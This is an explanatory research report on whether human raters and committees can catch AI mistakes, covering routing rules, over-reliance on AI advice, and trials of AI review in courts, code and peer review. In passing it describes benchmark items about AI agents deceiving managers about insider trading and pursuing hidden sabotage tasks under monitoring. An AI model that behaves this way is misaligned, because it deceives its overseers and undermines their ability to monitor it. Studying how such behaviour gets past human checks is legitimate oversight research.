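
The committees scored 61.7% when they could see Sonnet's candidate answers, almost the same as the 62.5% they scored when they couldn't. But with the answers visible, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong.

The new share of useful corrections is 20.6% × 34.7%, or about 7.1% of items, and the ideal score falls to 65.3 + 7.1 = 72.4%. The reported percentages are enough to calculate the sizes of the remaining groups.

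| Of every 1,000 items | Unaided committees | Committees with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the committee right | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Committee's score | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Ideal router's score | 78.0% | 72.4% |

With the candidate answers, the committees got 48 more items right among those Sonnet could already answer and 56 fewer among those it couldn't, a net loss of eight. The loss is larger for a developer who has Sonnet, because the 48 add nothing to what Sonnet can do and the 56 were chances to catch its mistakes.

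The subtasks had a similar effect, although the committees' overall score rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. On the items Gemini got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini alone was right on 63.4% of items, so useful corrections fell from 13.2% to about 8.0% of all items. The ideal score, which is the best the committees and Gemini could reach together, therefore fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

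*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had already found this pattern on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people. AI explanations raised the human-AI team's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net improvement was minimal.

#### Other explanations for the drop

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that participants were randomly assigned to them, so the groups may have differed in skill or experience. On SafeAgentBench, 11 people supplied all 1,920 unaided ratings, about 175 each, while 43 people shared the same number of ratings in the subtask condition. The unaided raters therefore had much more practice, and Jain and colleagues think practice improved the raters in their own study.

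However, a difference in skill alone doesn't easily explain the results. More skilled raters should do better both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. Committees with either kind of help did better on one group of items and worse on the other.

A study can avoid the problem by having the same people answer before and after they see the AI's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (plus or minus about 14 points). The loss of right answers therefore also occurs when the same people are compared before and after advice.

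The advice raters saw could also differ from the AI's official answer. On FACTS Search and CulturalBench, Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when answering on their own, but not when helping raters. Some raters must therefore have seen worse advice than the model's own score suggests.

This can't account for the whole loss. The unaided committees made about 500 corrections of Sonnet, roughly 160 of them on the two datasets with search. The candidate answers removed about 220 corrections overall, so even if all 160 were lost, more than 50 of the lost corrections must have come from the other six datasets.

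Shi and colleagues also corrected two problems in the data. At one stage the unaided committees on FACTS Search had about seven ratings per question and the assisted ones about three, which made the unaided committees look better because more people voted. On CulturalBench, a program that read the answers had thrown out 25.8% of the unaided ones because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of those from the subtask condition.

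### Large gains and large losses

The overall averages changed little, but accuracy on some individual datasets changed much more. On the 58 held-out questions from Difference Awareness, the committees' accuracy rose from 37.9% to 69.0% with candidate answers and to 72.4% with subtasks. The committees still did no better than the AI that was helping them, since Gemini alone scored 72.4% and Sonnet scored 84.5%.

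On FACTS Search, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Most unaided committees could find the answers, but Sonnet made its suggestions without being able to look anything up. Accuracy on Liar's Bench fell by 6.2 points.

An average can also hide which kind of mistake became more common. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Both kinds of help made them more accurate on the safe plans, but for a robot, accepting an unsafe plan is usually the worse mistake.

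Help also often slowed raters down, greatly so on some datasets. Accuracy didn't consistently improve on the datasets where raters slowed down most.

### How raters came to follow wrong advice

The candidate answers were supposed to help when the AI's favourite was wrong and one of the alternatives was right, but raters rarely chose the right alternative. In such cases, among raters who picked a listed answer, only 11% chose the right one on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Both datasets have just two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The display hid the ranking, so the written reasons probably persuaded raters to choose the AI's favourite.

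In one example from Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent buys shares after an insider tip and then reports to its manager. The report mentions the tip, so the gold label is "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet offered both "deceptive", because the report tries to obscure the real reason for the trade, and "not deceptive", because it partly discloses that reason. All three assisted raters wrongly chose "deceptive", though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

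The subtasks misled raters in a different way. Raters were meant to answer the parts that were difficult for Gemini, but on CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. So most raters were checking Gemini's work rather than adding their own.

A model's help can mislead people even when its own answer is correct. The answer to one FACTS question was a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the assisted raters saw only its intermediate steps. Each of the three started from a different filled-in name and arrived at a different wrong director, though one had seen the right name along the way. Of the three raters without help, one found the right director.

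Some apparent over-reliance comes from faulty labels. The researchers examined a SHADE-Arena item on which assisted raters seemed to have accepted a wrong AI verdict, and found that the agent had done what the AI described. The label seems to record whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether its behaviour was suspicious.

### 260 ways of routing

Even with unaided committees, a router has to work out when to trust them. Shi and colleagues tried three rules:

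- Take the answer of whichever side is more confident.
- Take the committee's answer when the AI's confidence is below a fixed threshold.
- Predict from both confidence scores how likely each side is to be right, and take the likelier one.

They combined these with four measures of the AI's confidence and several ways of rescaling it, for each dataset and each pairing of a model with a rater group. This produced 260 configurations. For each one they reported the rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it is. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

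That comparison is demanding because the better source differs between datasets, and a developer may not know in advance which it is. Over the whole test set, choosing the more confident side raised the result from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. Perfect routing would have added about 12 points.

Confidence is too weak a signal to do much better. If you take one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement within the human committees. With Gemini, the prediction rule chose the AI on every item, so it missed all 418 available corrections.

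The missed corrections were mostly in the areas that matter most for safety. On SafeAgentBench, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena together, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by all three routers, one based on the AI's consistency and two versions of one based on the question itself. On the other five datasets, all three missed only 3% to 4%. On some unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule that accepts consistent answers never sent those tasks to the committee.

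The researchers trained several confidence estimators on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internals they could read. Even with this access, none of the estimators consistently beat the better single source across the datasets.

Assistance can also cancel the benefit of routing. On the item about the trading agent, Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a threshold rule would have passed the decision to people. Unaided raters would then have corrected Sonnet's mistake, but assisted raters would have repeated it.

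### The earlier version of the experiment

The newer study adapted both kinds of help from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. In that paper, the committees were much weaker than the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

| | Earlier experiment | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Unaided committees | 49.9% | 62.5% |
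| Useful corrections | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Ideal router | 77.8% | 78.0% |

The 8.9% came to 85 of 952 test items. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone, too small to distinguish from chance. The rules sent only nine of the 85 items to people, because GPT-5-mini was fairly confident on most of the others. Choosing the threshold on the test items themselves would still have scored only 69.5%.

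That study had also found that people did well on simple look-ups and at noticing social manipulation, while the AI did well on long chains of facts and technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model that read each question and chose between a human and an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patterns apparently did not carry over to the new items.

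With the older version of subtask help, committees got none of the 17 difficult deception items right, because GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it. In one conversation, a gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

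Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to state the purpose of the task and tie each subtask to it. The complete failure did not recur. On SHADE-Arena, which both studies used, committees with subtasks scored 71.7%, compared with about 61% for unaided committees. Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so the better subtasks may have done little more than pass Gemini's judgments on to the committees.

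The two studies differ on whether AI help makes people less accurate on items the AI gets wrong. The earlier one offered help only on items where the AI was unsure, and found no such loss. But without help, people were right on only 19.3% of the items GPT-5-mini got wrong, so they had few correct answers to lose. Shi and colleagues offered help on every item, including the many that people could already answer.

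### Designs still to test

Shi and colleagues suggest two designs that might preserve more corrections. One is to show evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did in fact-checking. The other is to ask for the rater's own judgement before showing any advice, which Tufano and colleagues also proposed for code review. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both on items where the AI is confidently wrong.

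## Trials with professionals, and the pooled record

Shi and colleagues recruited their raters from an online crowd. People trained in the work they are checking might make better use of an AI's help, and several trials have tested this. Pooled results from many fields give a first idea of what to expect.

### A hundred experiments combined

The hotel-review and bird-picture tasks come from one of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in their 2024 review. The papers report 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. To put scores from different tasks on one scale, the review uses Hedges' g, which is roughly

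(average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

If unaided raters average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means assisted raters average about 76. The table also includes an October 2026 update that covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
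| The better of people alone and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because it uses the higher of two measured scores, which may be high partly by luck. That bias is probably small when either the person or the AI is clearly stronger.

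In the 2024 review, the result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed losses (−0.27), while tasks in which they created something showed a small gain that could be due to chance (+0.19). Choosing the better of two answers is a fixed-option task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

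In more than 95% of these systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 items, someone who overrides it on items picked at random replaces a right answer nine times out of ten. Overriding helps only if people are right more often than the AI on the items where they overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting those items.

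#### The update for generative AI

In the update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, so the analysis can be repeated as new studies appear. The update covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers. A second AI from another company re-checked samples of 30 papers and agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later ones. The researchers also checked the work themselves, on equally small samples.

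Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the −0.35 comes from 54 experiments. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments but remains statistically significant. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the +0.53 may be too high.

In the update, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, and people did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. Both patterns come from comparing separate studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

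#### Raters who never learn the answer

The typical experiment in the 2024 review had one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers to see whether this mattered. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the correct answers, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, g was +0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero.

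None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference. If feedback does help, people who rate AI output for training are at a disadvantage, because nobody has a correct answer to show them for most items. Planting errors in the output is one of the few ways to give them feedback.

### Court papers with quotations attached

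When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company claiming the money without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

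They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it does the following.

1. It finds the relevant pages in the filings.
2. It copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A program checks that each one appears in the original and discards any that don't.
4. The assistant uses the remaining passages to write a short explanation and a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

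The reviewer sees the verdict, the explanation and the quotations, and can open the page that each quotation comes from.

The reviewers in the trial were 66 law students, not court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half had the assistant. Average accuracy across the requirements was 5.3 points higher with the assistant, and reviewers spent 26% less time on each requirement.

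| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18%* |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7%* |
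| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

*Not statistically significant.

Averaged over the seven rows, the students scored 88.4% alone and 93.7% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored 92.7%. The assisted students' one-point lead over the assistant is too small to be sure of. This is still better than the pooled experiments would suggest, because the assistant was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement, yet the assisted students did not score below it overall.

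In this trial, only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in each group concerned a real defect, so a reviewer who approved everything would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the students with the assistant.

The reported rates imply that unaided students caught about 67 of the 89 defects and raised about 144 false alarms, while students with the assistant caught about 75 and raised about 76. The catch rate rose from about 75% to 84%, and false alarms fell by nearly half. Six of the eight extra catches came from the last row of the table, where false alarms also increased, so accuracy there barely changed.

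Contractors working with CriticGPT, by contrast, raised more false alarms than contractors working alone. This may be because CriticGPT only lists problems, which can only add to a reviewer's doubts, while the legal assistant also showed where the filings met a requirement, which could settle a doubt.

Students with the assistant did accept some wrong verdicts on cases that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

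#### How far this carries over to a court

The students had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and a checklist that the court does not use. Even the unaided students were stricter than the court, which had granted all 92 requests in one random sample although six had major defects. The assistant might therefore help court staff more than it helped the students, or the staff, who have less time, might accept its mistakes more readily.

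The gold labels also came from law students, three per case, who followed detailed guidelines. The assistant breaks each requirement into the same smaller questions the students answered, which may have given it an advantage. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court itself.

### Code reviews that took as long to check

The code-review trial by Tufano and colleagues differs from the court trial in seriousness and speed. Professional developers found half of the planted issues with or without a GPT-4 review, but those with the review reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 without it.

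Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the additional issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious enough to block the code). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones found by unaided developers 1.8, and GPT-4's extra ones 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments suggested adding explanations to code that was already clear. On another program, GPT-4 missed that a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) was using base 8.

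The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. Their reviews were about 28 sentences long instead of 16, but the developers were no more confident in the result.

Reviews took a median of 37 minutes unaided, 42 with GPT-4's help and 50 with a perfect list of the planted issues. With only 24 reviews in each group, these differences could be chance, so the trial doesn't show that help slowed developers down. But it also provides no evidence of the time savings seen among the law students.

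GPT-4 is now an old model, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a current model would list more of the serious bugs. Developers would then probably catch more bugs but might not save time, since they were no faster even with the perfect list.

### Teaching videos, rated before and after

Shi and colleagues proposed, among other designs, asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with 12 people who had teaching experience and at least an undergraduate degree. Each watched 12 teaching videos and rated them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's rating and reasons for each quality, said how far they agreed with it, and could change their own rating.

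The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered its ratings. Raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. Disagreement rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point ones.

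At those rates, the raters would be a weak safety check on a fairly reliable AI judge. If the AI were wrong on 10 of 100 ratings, a rater would object to about four of the 10 wrong ratings and nine of the 90 correct ones, so most objections would be mistaken.

The experts gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and they seldom changed it. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This limited the damage from the planted errors, but also the influence of the correct ratings.

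On the items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the gold label fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and they agreed with one another more. The trial had no group that rated the videos twice without the AI, so a second look alone might explain some of the gain. The gold label came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. When measured against averages of the experts' own first ratings, the gain was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

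The same problem makes it hard to say whether the AI or the experts were more accurate alone. The AI's ratings were off by 0.55 points when compared with the researcher's label, a smaller error than the experts made even with the AI's help. When compared with the experts' first ratings, they were off by 0.85 points, about the same as a typical expert's.

The AI caught at least one clear error that the experts missed. A biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The experts had teaching experience but weren't experts on the subject of every video.

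### Product videos without an answer key

The largest effect of an AI judge on trained reviewers comes from a commercial setting, and it is also the hardest to interpret. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that turns shop listings into 15-second video adverts. The videos often get the product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. An AI judge compares each scene with the shop's photographs, and company reviewers accept or reject its findings and add their own.

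On 60 adverts, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the judge's findings. Two reviewers who later saw the same adverts with the findings hidden marked an average of 26%, a difference of 31 points before rounding. One of the two had reviewed the adverts both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes when the findings were visible and 19% when they were hidden.

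The findings may have helped reviewers notice real defects, led them to mark scenes that were fine, or both. The adverts in this round have no gold labels, so Agarwaal and colleagues cannot tell how much of each happened.

A test on other adverts gives some idea. People labelled 120 scenes without seeing the judge's output, and the judge flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 clean ones. In the review round, it flagged 70% of scenes. If it made mistakes at the same rates there, then

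0.90 × defective share + 0.33 × clean share = 0.70,

which puts the defective share at about 65%. On that assumption, the reviewers who saw the findings were roughly right, and those who did not missed more than half of the defects. But if the judge had flagged 60% of the clean scenes in this round, only about a third of scenes were defective and the reviewers with findings marked far too many.

The labels may also be incomplete. Unaided people made them, and if unaided people miss subtle defects, some of the 30 "clean" scenes that the judge flagged were probably defective.

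The design of the review page could have encouraged reviewers to agree with the judge. Accepting a finding took one click, which copied it into the review, and any finding made the related question compulsory. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's product findings, though only 46% of its flags had matched the labels in the earlier test. The difference could be explained by more defects in the later adverts. Reviewers may also have trusted the judge too much, since crowd raters in the fact-checking experiments accepted wrong verdicts that came with reasons.

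The findings seemed to keep one reviewer attentive, the one who did the adverts both with and without them. Without the findings, the share of scenes this reviewer marked fell from 25% in the first 20 adverts to 12% in the last 20, and the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. Haste explains only part of the gap, because even in reviews without findings that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, only 35% of scenes were marked.

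### Why help worked in some trials and not others

#### Who is more accurate alone

People have more to gain from an AI's help when it far outperforms them, but they often don't get that benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who had it could have gained most of those points by copying its answers.

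*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people with AI assistance can also outperform unaided people just by copying the AI's answers. The law students would have gained about 4.3 of their 5.3 points by accepting every AI verdict, so their own judgment added at most about one point of accuracy.

In the code-review trial, there was little to gain from copying, because GPT-4 found slightly fewer of the planted issues than the developers did.

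#### How quickly a claim can be checked

The law students saved the most time where the evidence was scattered over many pages and a quotation could settle the question. They saved less when checking who had owned a debt, which takes some reasoning even with the documents at hand. They also saved little on the debtor's agreement, which reviewers could find in one place. Worledge and colleagues conclude that assistance is most promising where checking an answer is quicker than finding it.

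The product-video reviewers show a similar difference within one task. They accepted 90% of the judge's findings about garbled text, which anyone can see, but only 61% of those about shape, colour or logos, which they had to check against photographs. Either the judge was more often right about text or its findings there were easier to confirm.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a randomised study in which staff used an AI to screen cancer patients for clinical trials. They matched the accuracy of a manual search of patients' records in much less time.

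Explanations offer less protection against bad AI advice when they give reviewers nothing to check. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly help clinicians resist it.

#### Whether raters commit to a view first

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's seems to protect people's own judgement, but there is little evidence that it makes their final answers more accurate. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and others after. In both groups, the AI then compared the two opinions, noting where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who went first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference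 that could be due to chance. Clinicians without the AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

Asking people to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's output may make them too reluctant to revise it, as the low revision rates in the teaching-video trial suggest. A review of 52 health-care studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished first and handed over to the other.

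The stronger reason to collect people's answers before they see the AI's is that the two sets can then be combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining human and AI diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases gave more accurate results than either group alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. If the product-video reviewers had marked each scene before seeing the judge's findings, the records would at least show which defects they had noticed themselves.

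## Records of AI review in use

Journals, software companies and customer-service teams now use AI reviewers every day. Their records cover far more items than any trial could, since a trial takes up a few hours of each person's time. The records show how much gets reviewed, which suggestions people act on and where people focus their attention.

Records of AI review in use seldom include a gold label, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Researchers use substitutes for the label, such as experts' opinions of each criticism or whether the author later changed the work, but these don't all measure the same thing. A company that gives the AI to all its reviewers also has no comparable group working without it.

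### Reviews of papers in Nature journals

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the researchers had three AI models review the same early version of each manuscript. The AI reviewers could read the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, which the scientists spent 469 hours rating.

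The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. After rating a paper's criticisms, they picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers. In the table, a "fully useful" criticism is correct, well evidenced and of the highest significance.

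| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Fully useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the best human, but their correct criticisms mattered more. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure, and the other two models' scores were too close to the best human's to tell apart. The best human is a demanding baseline, because the scientists chose that reviewer with hindsight, while an editor has to choose reviewers in advance.

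The AI reviewers had an advantage, though, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained about nine. A reviewer limited to five will probably leave out the weakest points, which raises the share of good ones. The best human reviewers' criticisms earned the top rating 544 times, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's. Authors therefore got about twice as many fully useful points from their best human reviewer, along with more that they could ignore.

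AI reviewers can check a paper's code, which reviewers short of time often skip. For a paper on simulating molecules, the AI reviewer read the code and found that a central calculation had no safeguard against a kind of input that makes it fail. It ran the calculation on such an input and got an error. A human reviewer of the same paper asked for a comparison with an established method and asked whether the approach would work with more advanced ones. Both kinds of comment are useful.

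The AI reviewers made most of their incorrect criticisms because they knew too little about a subfield's conventions, lost track of details across long papers and supplements, or treated minor issues as serious.

The ratings are uncertain. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first on correctness 85.8% of the time. But the scientists called most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time. They could probably also recognise the AI's criticisms, which came in a fixed format with quotations attached. That format may have raised the AI's ratings for evidence in particular.

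#### Several AI reviewers, one opinion

About 26% of the AI's criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of them correct, though these criticisms tended to matter less than those that human reviewers also raised.

The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one AI review with each in another AI review of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, and one shared point makes up a larger proportion of the pairs when both reviews are short. At the average lengths of about four points per AI review and nine per human review, two AI reviews would have nearly four matching pairs and two human reviews would have fewer than three, so a second AI reviewer would add little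 to the first.

Three AI reviews together covered 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, so authors who received only AI reviews would miss more than half of those criticisms. These figures only compare reviewers with one another, so they don't measure the share of a paper's actual flaws that reviewers catch.

### An AI review for every conference paper

The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI research, used AI reviews during its selection of papers in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI system examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers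 in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points on a five-point scale) for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more often and contained somewhat more technical errors, much as the scientists found with the Nature papers.

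Different mixes of people rated the AI and human reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors have reason to resent a human reviewer who gave their paper a low score, and the AI gave no scores. Biswas and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. Participation was also voluntary, and authors submitted 575 responses about AI reviews, for nearly 23,000 papers.

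Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had raised concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. The AI reviews may have contained little that affected their decisions, or they may have been reluctant to revise an opinion, as the teachers rating videos were. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the conference chose better papers, because every paper received an AI review.

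### A hundred errors in psychology papers

These records lack a catch rate, which can be measured by planting errors in papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten published psychology papers and gave the altered papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some errors were false statements and others were deletions, such as removing a sentence on how the main measure was calculated. Litvak made the errors subtler after a first set proved too easy.

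The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Litvak also cites a study in which Chenhao Tan's research group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and the best setup found 71.6% of them.

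Litvak did not test human reviewers, so we don't know whether 71 is better or worse than a psychologist would do. Litvak also did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments were surely valid, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked them.

The 93 errors that the systems caught between them would be harder to use in practice. The 11 systems on the leaderboard made about 3,600 comments in total, or roughly 360 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but someone would still have to sort them and reject the mistaken ones.

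Pooling helped, although the AI reviewers of the Nature papers tended to repeat one another. The length of the reviews may explain the difference. When each model names only its five most important criticisms, the models tend to choose the same ones, but when each makes dozens of comments, they have more room to differ. An AI model also decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only a few of those decisions by hand.

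### What developers do with AI suggestions

Code review leaves the most detailed records, because the software that stores a project keeps every comment and later edit. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, and reviewers comment on particular lines before the project accepts ("merges") it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 of these line-by-line conversations from 300 open-source projects, covering 2022 to November 2025.

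Reviewers on these projects can propose replacement code that the programmer can apply directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change remained in the merged version. By this measure, programmers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of AI suggestions.

The AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, and the human reviewers made 25,673. Based on the adoption rates, programmers adopted about 14,600 of the AI suggestions and 14,500 of the human ones, leaving roughly 73,000 AI suggestions and 11,000 human ones unused.

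An AI suggestion that goes unused may still have identified a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the programmer had fixed the issue in another way, so the AI had evidently found a real problem. These cases may not be typical, because at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment.

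The adoption rate also doesn't measure what a reviewer missed. In the trial by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept most of GPT-4's points, although it had missed more than half of the planted issues. Social pressure may affect adoption, since a human reviewer can often refuse to approve a change until the programmer deals with a comment, while a programmer can usually ignore an AI comment without consequence. Some of the human comments may come from people who used an AI privately, which the records cannot show.

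Reported rates vary widely because "adoption" can mean several things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the conversation and repairing the problem. It cites a deployment at the company Beko where developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. That figure isn't comparable with 16.6%, because a developer can close a comment without changing any code.

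### Human attention as code volume grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

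Pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company used AI review to make up for most of the shortfall in reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
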